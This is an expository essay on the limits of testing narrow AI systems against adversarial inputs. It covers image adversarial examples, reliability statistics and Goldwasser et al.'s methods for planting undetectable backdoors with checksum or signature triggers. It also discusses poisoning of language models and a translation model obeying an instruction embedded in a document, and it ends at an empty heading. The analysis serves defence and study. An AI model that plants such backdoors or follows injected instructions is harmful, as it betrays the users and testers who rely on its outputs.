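# Adversarial inputs and the testability of narrow AI systems

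## Narrow AI systems and the claim that they can be tested

Developers build and train a narrow AI system for a single bounded task, such as labelling photographs, filtering email or playing Go. A general system takes on many kinds of task. One common argument for building AI out of many narrow systems is that developers can test each one thoroughly before anyone relies on it, because they know the task in advance and can write tests that cover it.

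The main counterexample is adversarial inputs, which an adversary chooses or constructs to make the system fail. The adversary may be a person, a program or an optimisation process that searches automatically for the input on which the system does worst. Image classifiers pass their ordinary tests and then mislabel almost every picture that an attacker has prepared for them, and Go programs stronger than any human player lose to opponents trained to exploit them. Few AI systems have narrower jobs than these. The dispute is over what someone can conclude from a passed test. The conclusion may be about average-case performance, which is how often the system is right on inputs like those the testers drew, or about worst-case performance, which is how the system does on the most damaging input within some stated set.

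### Drexler's case for task-focused services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, Drexler (2019) made the claim about testing as part of a much larger proposal. He described advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a growing stock of systems that each perform some task for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translation, speech recognition and internet search are services in this sense, and so is developing new services. He offered this as an alternative to a picture then common among people who worked on AI safety, in which advanced AI is a single agent with general intelligence that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. He argued that the services together could do everything people want from a general agent, though no single service would need general abilities.

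The proposal makes AI systems easier to test by separating their development from their use. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software, while learning continues in a separate development process that pools experience from many deployed copies and issues upgrades. Testers therefore examine the same program that users will later run. If an agent rewrites itself while in use, earlier test results describe a program that no longer exists. Drexler says perhaps the most important advantage of the separation is that stable products made for specific purposes "lend themselves to extensive pre-deployment testing and validation".

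When he compares services with general agents, he again observes that developers can test the parts of a structured system one at a time, and can reuse a well-tested vision or motion-planning component in a system with a new purpose. They can also test a component in several settings. A component on its own, such as a model that predicts what people will approve of, has no wider goals and so no incentive to deceive its testers. Good behaviour from a goal-directed agent is harder to interpret, because the agent may behave well only during the test. Later, in suggestions for interim safety guidelines, he notes that practical systems perform bounded tasks and that developers already test them before deployment. He recommends writing this practice into the guidelines.

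Drexler words his claims modestly. He says that products lend themselves to testing, which means that testing is feasible but leaves open what a good result proves. In the suggested guidelines, testing helps people learn what a system can do and draws attention to possible failures and surprises, and predictable behaviour helps safety even when it is imperfect. For self-driving vehicles, Drexler writes that tests before release deal with the errors that vehicles routinely encounter, and updates deal with rare events after they have happened. He supports this with a calculation. If N vehicles share one learning process and developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the probability that any particular vehicle ever meets a given error is at most 1/N, or one in a million for a fleet of a million.

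That calculation assumes that errors turn up by accident, one vehicle at a time, with time to repair the software after the first. But all N vehicles run the same software, so an input that defeats one will probably defeat the rest. An attacker who finds such an input can keep it secret, then use it against many vehicles on the same day, before anyone can repair the software. The shared software that lets the whole fleet benefit quickly from lessons learned in accidents also makes a single weakness worth an attacker's effort.

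Drexler does not discuss adversarial examples in any of the three passages on testing. He does list "adversarial manipulation" among the conventional risks that rapid progress makes more urgent, and he recommends adversarial checks, in which some systems look for faults in the work of others. But he does not ask in those remarks how such manipulation would affect the evidence that a passed test provides.

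### Trained classifiers and held-out tests

A classifier, a program that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list, is the simplest system on which to examine the claim. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset for classifiers, contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats, frogs, ships and trucks. Instead of writing rules for what each class looks like, developers train a neural network, which is a long formula containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on photographs whose correct labels they know. For each photograph, the formula produces ten scores, one per class. A training procedure measures how far these scores are from the correct answer and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the photographs, the developers freeze the parameters. The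 classifier is then a fixed function that computes ten scores for any image and labels it with the highest-scoring class.

Such a function gives an answer for every input of the right shape. A ten-class classifier shown a teapot, a blank square or random coloured static still returns one of its ten labels, unless the developers have added a way for it to decline. A system's input space is the set of all inputs it will accept and answer. The intended inputs, those the designers had in mind for the task, may be a tiny part of that space.

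It is also hard to tell from the parameters what rule the classifier follows. Drexler considers this opacity normal for deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and thinks it unwise to assume it will go away. He rests his hopes for control on what developers can observe and restrict from outside, such as the information a system receives and the objective they train it for. Testing is so important to the case for narrow systems partly because engineers who cannot read a system's mechanism have to rely largely on its behaviour.

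Developers usually test an image classifier on labelled photographs that they have kept out of its training. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training photographs, so a high score on those would show little. CIFAR-10 reserves 10,000 of its 60,000 photographs for testing. If the classifier labels 9,500 of them correctly, its accuracy is 95 per cent, and the developers expect about the same on new photographs of the same sort.

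That expectation depends on the photographs in use being "of the same sort" as the reserved ones, which means that both come from the same test distribution. The test distribution is the probability distribution from which testers draw the test inputs, and it specifies, roughly, which inputs can turn up and how often. When the photographs in use also come from it, the reserved ones are a fair sample of them, just as a few thousand voters picked at random are a fair sample of an electorate. But test results can mislead when an adversary chooses the inputs, as a good poll can mislead about an election in which a rival party decides who may enter the polling station.

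### The argument in four premises

To get from narrowness to safety one needs more than Drexler's cautious wording supplies. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The system has one bounded task.
2. Because the task is bounded, developers can describe the inputs that the system will meet and can draw samples of them.
3. Because the samples resemble what the system will meet, performance on the samples predicts performance in use.
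4. The system is therefore testable: a good result before deployment is good evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

The fourth statement is the conclusion of the first three and a premise in the wider case for building AI out of narrow parts.

Adversarial inputs do not undermine the first premise, because labelling photographs remains a bounded task however many attackers there are. A bounded task also limits what a system can do when it goes wrong, a claim Drexler defends at length under another heading. Surplus abilities use computing resources, so developers who optimise a system for one job tend to remove the others; an efficient text-translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. Likewise, a fooled image classifier does nothing worse than print a wrong label. This limit on the kinds of output is a real advantage, but it does not limit how often the output is wrong. Optimisation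 for the task cannot set that limit by itself either, because training penalises errors on the inputs that developers use for training, and an error on a very different input may carry no penalty.

The first problem is in the second premise, which assumes that a bounded task has a describable set of inputs. A task defines what a system is for, but the inputs the system receives depend on who can send them. Designers of an image classifier can describe the inputs they intend, such as photographs of ten kinds of thing, but the finished system accepts its whole input space, and an adversary can search any part of that space they can reach.

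For many trained systems, even the description of the intended inputs is informal. Drexler points out that developers of translation systems don't write a formal specification of what it means to translate a language. The task is implicit in the training data, the objective and the limits on resources. He considers this an advantage of narrow systems because developers can keep a system focused on a task they could never define exactly. However, it is a disadvantage for testing. Without a specification, testers have to use the collection of examples as the description of the inputs, so their tests will miss whatever the collection lacks.

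Gaps of this kind exist even without an adversary. Drexler gives the example of children running after balls, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a system that learned about people only from road traffic may predict such a child's behaviour badly. He proposes training the component that models human behaviour on a wider range of settings than the one application provides. This is sensible, and it works for gaps that somebody can think of or that data from elsewhere happens to fill, but an adversary looks for the gaps that remain.

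The third premise fails in a different way. Test results predict performance in use only if the inputs in use come from the test distribution or something close to it. An adversary picks inputs because the system gets them wrong, so the rarity of errors, which the test measured, stops mattering. If a classifier errs on one natural photograph in a million, ordinary users will seldom see a mistake, but someone who has found one of those photographs can submit it repeatedly and see a mistake every time. The tester's figure of one in a million is correct for natural photographs, but it doesn't predict how often the classifier will fail under attack.

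These two failures can occur separately, as in Go. The rules of Go define every legal position exactly, so a developer can describe the possible inputs completely and generate unlimited samples by having the program play against itself. But a complete description does not help the developer predict which positions a hostile opponent will steer the game towards, so the developer has no reason to expect those positions to resemble the sampled ones.

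Reuse also weakens the third premise, even without an adversary. If developers take a vision component that did well in warehouses and build it into a delivery vehicle, the earlier test results only show how it performs in warehouses. The saving that Drexler expects from well-tested parts therefore depends partly on how closely the new inputs resemble those in the original test.

The argument can be defended for the many systems whose inputs no one has both a motive and an opportunity to choose. A classifier that sorts bolts under a fixed camera inside a factory receives only images of bolts, so inferring its performance in use from its performance on samples may be perfectly sound. Held-out tests can therefore still be useful despite the counterexample, but the argument's conclusion needs a condition about where the inputs come from, and narrowness of task does not provide one. Drexler's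 remark about deception has a similar limit. A component without goals of its own has no reason to mislead its testers, but people outside the system can still be adversaries.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

Some of the argument's appeal comes from the word "narrow", which can refer to three properties. A system has a narrow purpose if it does one job, has had a narrow test if it was tested on a restricted range of inputs, and has a small input space if it accepts few different inputs. A small input space makes a system easy to test, because testers can check every input, but a system with a narrow purpose usually does not have a small input space.

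The ten-class image classifier has a narrow purpose but a very large input space. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images, of which the CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000.

Restricting attention to realistic images does not help the tester much, even though nearly all of these images are static that no camera would ever record. If each value in a single photograph of a ship can move by at most 8 steps up or down, a change that a person would hardly notice, then each value has up to 17 possibilities and the photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² near-copies, about 10³⁷⁸⁰. All of them look like the same ship, and a held-out test that contains the original photograph checks only one of them.

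A huge input space makes a program untestable only if nobody can read the rule the program follows. Engineers trust a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers after checking a small fraction of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible pairs, because they understand how it adds and know that the method treats all pairs alike. They have no comparable grounds for assuming that if a trained classifier labels one image correctly, it will also label similar images correctly.

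Go has a smaller input space, but it is still too large to list. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹ arrangements, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². The rules forbid arrangements in which a group of stones has no empty point next to it, which leaves about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, a little over 1% of the total. Games between strong players reach a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of these. A Go program can therefore have a narrow purpose, exact rules and a narrow test distribution while most of the legal positions it could face remain untested.

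At the other extreme, a network that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision may take just five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. If engineers divide the range of each number into 100 steps, they get 10¹⁰ combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. An input space this small also makes mathematical proof practical.

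Translation differs from all of these because its purpose is narrow while nearly everything else about it is broad. Drexler describes a translation system as a function that takes one string of text and returns another. He argues that the best such system would draw on psychology, history, chemistry and much else, because people want texts on all these subjects translated. He takes this to show that a well-bounded task can draw on unbounded knowledge. Such a task can also have an enormous input space. A string of 100 characters, about the length of a short sentence, can take 95¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷, if each character is one of the 95 printable ASCII characters. That is more than the number of legal Go positions.

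Even a narrow system can be tested on too narrow a range of inputs. If testers use only sharp, well-lit photographs with the object in the centre, an image classifier will probably score higher, but the score will mean less. When a developer reports that a narrow system did extremely well in testing, it is worth checking how varied the test inputs were.

### Three kinds of adversarial input

An adversary can use only the part of a large input space that they can reach. A system's attack surface is that part, together with any other channels through which the adversary can act on the system. A threat model is a statement of what the adversary knows, what they can change and what resources they have. An attacker who can alter a digital image before it reaches a classifier has a larger attack surface than one who can only put a sticker on the object in front of the camera. Within the attack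 surface, adversaries use three kinds of inputs, which differ in how they relate to the intended inputs.

One kind of adversarial input is nonsense that the system was never meant to judge. For example, an image classifier may label a square of coloured static "frog", with a score close to the maximum. The classifier has to return some label, even for static. Such inputs are a problem for the second premise of the argument because they fall outside any description of the inputs that the designers would have given.

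A classifier can also fail on a slightly altered version of an intended input. An attacker takes a photograph of a ship that the classifier labels correctly and changes many of its pixel values by a few steps each, choosing every change to raise the score for "truck". The altered photograph looks the same to a person and fits the designers' description of the inputs as well as the original did, but the classifier mislabels it. Good results on sampled photographs therefore do not show that the classifier will correctly label photographs chosen by an attacker.

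The remaining kind is a legal input that ordinary use almost never produces. A Go player may build a formation so odd, or so unprofitable against a competent opponent, that it hardly ever appears in the games from which the program learned. If the program misjudges the formation, the player wins. The player has not tampered with anything, and a developer cannot tell the program to refuse the position, because the rules allow it.

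The distinctions are clearest for images and board games. They are harder to apply, and perhaps more useful, for systems that take text as input, such as a spam filter, which sorts email into wanted and unwanted. Random characters that slip past the filter count as nonsense, and they do little harm because the recipient deletes them. Spammers usually make slight changes: a digit in place of a letter, a space in the middle of a suspicious word, a paragraph of innocent prose added below the advertisement. These changes are slight because the advertisement still makes the same offer, even though a reader can easily see the misplaced digit. For a photograph, "slight" referred instead to the size of a numerical change. Email has no rulebook to define unusual but legal inputs, and the nearest equivalent is a courteous, correctly spelled business letter that opens a fraud of a type missing from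 the filter's training data. A spammer who keeps editing an old advertisement will eventually have written a new letter, but no single edit marks the point where a slight change becomes an unusual input.

Spam filters also show that an input can be both intended and adversarial, because designers build them to handle messages from people who want to defeat them. The designers test a filter on spam sent in the past, but senders can find out what gets through and change what they send. High accuracy on last year's spam therefore doesn't establish that the filter will be as accurate on new spam.

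A translation service differs because its users normally want it to succeed. The adversary is more likely to be the author of the text, who writes a web page, contract or product label expecting others to read it through the service. Nonsense can do more damage here than in email. If the service turns a string of repeated syllables into a fluent sentence, a reader who does not know the original language cannot tell that the sentence corresponds to nothing. A slight change, such as one transposed letter in the name of a medicine, might lead the service to produce the name of another medicine, even though a native reader would correct the error without noticing it.

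Drexler offers translation as an example of a safe service, meaning that it handles one text at a time and has no plans beyond it. A mistranslated medicine name does not contradict him, but it shows that safety in this sense has little to do with accuracy under attack.

Unusual but legal input is the hardest kind for a translation service to handle. Suppose the service runs on a general language model, a system that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. A document contains a sentence telling the reader to disregard the rest and write something else. The service should translate that sentence like any other, but it may follow the instruction instead. Blocking such sentences would not solve the problem, because they can be a legitimate part of the text. A novelist might have written one as dialogue, and the publisher would expect to find it in the translation.

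## What a passed test shows about the worst case

An input is a failure if the system answers it wrongly. The average-case error, written p, is the probability that a random input from the test distribution is a failure. The worst-case error is defined for a stated set of inputs, such as all legal Go positions or all near-copies of one photograph, and is 1 if the set contains any failures and 0 if it contains none. A system can have an average-case error of one in a billion and a worst-case error of 1.

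### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw n inputs independently from the test distribution and the system answers all of them correctly. If the system fails on each input with probability p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can reject every value of p large enough to make the result too unlikely to believe.

For 95% confidence, statisticians reject any failure probability p that would give a system less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. The boundary lies where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system passes all n tests, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about 3/n. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, since a system with a failure probability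 above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

Ten thousand clean tests, the most the CIFAR-10 test set allows, give a bound of 0.0003. If the system handles a million inputs a day from the same distribution, there could be up to 300 failures a day within that bound. The real number could be much lower, even zero, but the testers cannot tell from this test. To lower the bound to one failure a day, they need three million clean tests.

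### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers who build software for aircraft ran into this problem decades ago, even with no adversary involved. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight, though the figure formally excluded software faults. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and an aircraft has many such systems.

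Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. The system receives a stream of inputs and fails on each with probability p, so it fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. On average it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Testers would therefore wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. A reliable estimate would take even longer because it requires more than one failure.

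Butler and Finelli then examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers repair it. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

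The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together only about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a 100-year test would most likely reveal no joint failure. Confirming the independence would take about as much testing as confirming the reliability directly.

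Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. This exception seems to fit many narrow AI systems, since a computer can run stored photographs through a classifier much faster than a camera would supply them. But someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, and they warn that this often makes a test slower than real use. For photographs, it usually means paying people to label them.

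Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. On their analysis, if an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only an even chance of another thousand. To have an even chance of 10⁹ more, the observer must already have seen 10⁹, which is about 114,000 years. An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that initial confidence. In one of their examples, engineers who want a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours but will test for only 10³ hours essentially have to believe in the 10⁶ before they start.

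These calculations also assume that the test inputs resemble those the program will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and that they know of no way to predict it in one environment from a measurement in another.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held, as they explained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the simulation and the procedure for judging answers then limited what the tests could establish. They also objected to being cited for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*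 (Ashmore, 2014) is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the arithmetic, which rules out only claims that are very strong relative to the amount of testing behind them.

### When an adversary picks the input

Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. That rarity does not limit an adversary who can repeat a failing input at will.

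Let F be the set of inputs on which the system fails, and let Q be the distribution of inputs in use. The failure rate in use is the probability of F under Q. If nobody interferes and Q is the test distribution, this rate is p. An adversary who knows one input in F and can submit anything can put all of Q's probability on that input, which makes the failure rate 1. If the adversary sends all of the day's million inputs, the system fails on every one, when it might otherwise have failed on 300.

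The size of p no longer affects the damage, but it does affect how easily an adversary can find a failure by chance. Someone who submits random inputs needs 1/p attempts on average. That is about 3,300 when p is 0.0003, which takes a program seconds or minutes, and 10¹² when p is 10⁻¹². A very low average-case error therefore protects a system from people who guess at random, but not from people who have some way of telling where the failures are.

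### Two systems that pass the same tests

More careful statistics cannot overcome this limit. A flawed system could give the same answers as one that is always correct, except on a small set of inputs T, where it is always wrong. Even if T has probability 10⁻¹² under the test distribution, an attacker who knows an input in T can make the flawed system fail whenever they like.

Testers receive one of the two systems without being told which, and run a million random tests. Each test misses T with probability 1 − 10⁻¹², so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻¹²)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.999999. When they all miss, the testers' records are identical to those they would have obtained from the other system, so any rule for turning records into a verdict gives both systems the same verdict.

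A rule that accepts the sound system with probability a must therefore accept the flawed one with probability at least a − 0.000001. Testers who want to approve sound systems will approve this flawed one almost every time. The rule of three still gives a correct upper bound, because p is at most 0.000003 for both systems. To have a 95% chance of hitting T, the testers would need about 3 × 10¹² tests, which would take 95 years at a thousand tests a second.

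*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this kind of argument to derive a lower bound on testers' error in estimating risk. Suppose that dangerous inputs have probability ε in testing and δ in use, and that the system's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by L between dangerous and ordinary inputs. Then for any method of estimating the risk in use from m random tests, there is some system for which the expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. If an attacker always submits dangerous inputs and each causes a complete failure, then δ and L are both 1, and the bound is just under 0.25 for our two systems. The actual error is nearer 0.5, because the true risk is 0 for one system and 1 for the other, and the testers almost always have to give both the same estimate.

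Srivastava shows that choosing each test input based on earlier answers doesn't help if the dangerous set is scattered at random, with every input having probability ε of belonging to it. Earlier answers then give no information about whether a new input is dangerous, so m tests find a dangerous input with probability at most mε. But random scattering hampers the attacker just as much. Srivastava points out that such a set has an expected probability of ε under any distribution of inputs in use, so dangerous inputs can be much more common in use than in testing only if somebody has information that the testers lack. Attackers may have that information because they studied the system's parameters or built the flaw themselves.

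### Flaws that no efficient test will find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied the second possibility in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on held-back data and finds it accurate. However, the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the answer for any applicant by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to people who want loans.

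Their simplest construction produces a system very close to the flawed one above. The company takes an honestly trained neural network and adds a checksum, a small calculation on the input. The checksum divides the input numbers into n groups, computes whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, and compares the results with a secret pattern of n bits. If all n match, the sign of one designated input number determines the answer. Otherwise the network answers as usual. Any given input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹³ when n is 40. An attacker who knows the pattern can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. Selecting the answer may take one more flip, so when n is 40 the attacker changes at most 41 numbers.

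Engineers who read the network's parameters could discover the checksum and use it themselves. A stronger construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The altered classifier treats part of its input as a message and part as a signature. It gives the answer the message specifies if the signature is valid, and the original classifier's answer otherwise. The attacker only has to overwrite a few hundred bits of an input with a valid signature. In a small colour photograph, these could be the lowest bits of the pixel values, where nobody would see the difference.

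Testers can expose this flaw only by submitting an input that contains a valid signature, which would mean forging one. Goldwasser and colleagues use this to prove that no efficient tester who sees only the classifier's answers can tell it from the original. A tester is efficient if the testing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter, here the length of the signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient program can reverse, except in a negligible share of cases. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography would fail without them. Under the same assumption, even testers who can read the classifier's code cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original, although they might notice the signature-checking routine and become suspicious.

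For some training methods, the company can also hide the routine. Goldwasser and colleagues show this for random Fourier features, a method that fixes most of a network's parameters at random and trains only the last layer. The company follows the method but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random and conceal a secret. Adding the secret to an input reverses the answer. No efficient program can recognise the altered network, even with full access to its parameters and training data, if certain lattice problems are hard. Lattices are regular arrays of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find an approximately shortest step between two of the points. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the secret is added can recover the secret by subtracting one from the other.

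These theorems concern what a dishonest developer could build and do not show that honest training produces such flaws. They also make it harder to establish a classifier's resistance to attack by examining the finished product. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest developer could produce a classifier that nobody can efficiently tell from a robust one, yet every input to it would have an adversarial near-copy. Drexler's plan to reuse well-tested components is vulnerable to this, because the developer who tests a component may have bought it from somebody else.

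*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoning, a common way to install a backdoor, cannot give this kind of secrecy. The attacker adds examples to a model's training data, labelled according to a secret rule for which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. If training installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

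The result does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, because they work through the classifier's code or the random numbers used in training. It also gives limited help before a system is released, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko expects these examples to come from deliberate attempts to break the system or from investigations after an attack, so testers who have seen no attack may not have any.

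### What would justify a conclusion about the worst case

The two-systems argument works because a system's answers on tested inputs don't constrain its answers on other inputs. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues make a similar complaint about machine learning in general in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They argue that developers train and test systems on individual cases, which is a poor way to assess how completely a system covers its task. To conclude anything about the worst case, testers need a further premise that connects the inputs they tried with the inputs they didn't.

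They might assume, for instance, that every fault affects at least one input in a thousand. In that case, 3,000 random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that there are no faults. But the software faults that surface once in 5,000 years contradict this assumption, and the checksum shows how easily someone can build a network that violates it.

A better premise is a known bound on how fast the system's output changes between inputs. A classifier's margin on an input is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. Suppose engineers know a number K, called a Lipschitz constant, such that changing each input number by at most r changes the margin by at most K × r. If K is 10 and a test finds a margin of 0.5, that one test shows that the classifier is right on all of the infinitely many inputs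 whose numbers each differ from the tested input's by less than 0.05, provided the correct class is the same for all of them.

To settle every case, testers can lay out a grid of test inputs so that no possible input is far from one of them. Take a network with five inputs, such as the one that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, and scale each input to run from 0 to 1. With a radius of 0.01, each grid value covers an interval of width 0.02, so 50 values cover one input and 50⁵, or about 312 million, combinations cover all five. At a thousand tests a second this takes less than four days. If the margin exceeds 0.01 × K at every grid point, the network has no failures anywhere in its input space, and an adversary has nothing to look for. (For networks this small, engineers can also replace the grid with a mathematical proof.)

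The result depends heavily on K. If K is ten times larger, the same margins justify a radius of only 0.001, and the grid grows to about 3 × 10¹³ points. Testing them at a thousand points per second would take almost a thousand years.

The number of tests needed depends even more on the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, each with 256 possible values. With a radius of 8 steps, or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, one grid value covers 17 of those values, so each input needs 16 grid values. The complete grid has 16³⁰⁷² points, about 10³⁶⁹⁹. No conceivable computer could run that many tests, even though labelling ten kinds of object is arguably a simpler job than steering aircraft away from each other.

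Testers can still make a more limited claim about images. If the margin on one photograph is more than K × 8/255, that single test covers all of the photograph's near-copies within 8 steps, without a grid. With a margin of 0.5, K has to be below about 16. By checking this condition on a random sample of photographs, testers can also estimate how often it will hold for new photographs from the same distribution. But they learn nothing about how the classifier handles inputs far from the ones they checked, and some attackers can use such inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a malicious program doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless one, as long as it gets past the detector.

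Testers also cannot find K by running more tests, because a steep change could lie between the tested inputs, just as T did. Littlewood and Strigini ruled out continuity assumptions for ordinary software, whose behaviour can jump when a single bit changes. The scores of most neural networks change continuously, so a finite K usually exists and engineers can calculate an upper bound from the parameters. The simplest way is to multiply the greatest amounts by which each layer can magnify a change. For ten layers that each magnify changes by up to three times, the result is 59,049. With a margin of 0.5, the guaranteed radius is less than 0.00001, far smaller than one step in a pixel value. The network's scores may change much more slowly than this bound allows, but the calculation cannot establish that.

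Engineers can limit how quickly a classifier's output changes with its input, instead of measuring it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages a classifier's outputs over many slightly altered copies of the input. Two inputs that are close together have nearly the same average, whatever the classifier does inside, so the method works even on a classifier supplied by a dishonest company. But it protects only against changes up to a size set by how widely it averages, and averaging more widely makes the answers less accurate. It doesn't stop attackers who can make larger changes without anyone noticing.

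### What sampling does establish

A single failure proves more about the worst case than any number of passes. If testers find one in a stated set, the worst-case error over that set is 1, and no further testing can change it. Failures also give a lower bound on the share of photographs that have at least one near-copy the classifier gets wrong. Every photograph counts as a near-copy of itself, so this share cannot be smaller than the ordinary error rate. If a classifier mislabels 5% of photographs from the test distribution, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and testers can raise the lower bound only by finding more failures.

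When nobody is choosing inputs to cause trouble, the average-case error is usually what people need to know, and random sampling estimates it well. A classifier that makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test photographs has an error rate between about 4.6% and 5.4%, with 95% confidence. Researchers can also estimate the probability of failures too rare to turn up in a random sample. These estimates need correct labels, a fixed classifier and inputs that keep coming from the test distribution. The bolt-sorting factory can arrange all three. If its classifier sorts 30,000 randomly chosen bolts without a mistake, the factory can be 95% confident that it will missort no more than about one in 10,000, and can compare that figure with what a missorted bolt costs.

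## Adversarial examples against image classifiers

An attacker can use the calculation that developers use to train a neural network to search for its errors, instead of guessing where it fails. Training adjusts each parameter to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixel values slightly to raise the loss. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

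### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change to an image's pixel values that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation routine that balances the size of the change against the loss for the wrong label. They tested networks that read handwritten digits, a network trained on frames from YouTube, and AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs. For every image they tried, they found an altered copy that looked almost the same to a person but that the network misclassified. They could make AlexNet label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

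The researchers compared these chosen changes with random ones on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 (no ink) to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible, but a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Chosen changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. One network labelled all its training images correctly with random noise of 0.1 added, but got every one wrong after a chosen change of 0.058.

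Szegedy and colleagues also calculated a layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound for AlexNet. It comes to about 790,000, far too large to rule out adversarial examples.

Earlier the same year, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) described a similar attack from computer security, where people assume that someone will try to evade the classifier. Biggio and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 in small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the classifier's score for "3". The classifier soon labelled it a 7, although it hardly looked like one. When they added a term that favoured images resembling real 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. The same method defeated detectors of malicious PDF files. Biggio and colleagues concluded that the usual performance evaluations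 are unsuitable for judging security because they assume that the distribution of inputs stays the same.

Both attacks took many steps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to one step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function reduces each of these rates to +1 or −1, so the attacker changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε at 0.25, this made one network mislabel 89.4% of the MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits easily.

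### Chosen changes and random changes

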